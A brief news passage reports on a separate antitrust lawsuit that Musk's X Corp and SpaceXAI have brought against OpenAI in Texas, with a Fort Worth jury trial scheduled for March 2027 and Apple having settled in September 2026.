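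Two of Musk's companies, X Corp and SpaceXAI, are also suing OpenAI in a separate antitrust case in Texas. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear it in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple, the other defendant, settled in September 2026. The case concerns the market for AI chatbots, not what Altman and Brockman promised Musk.
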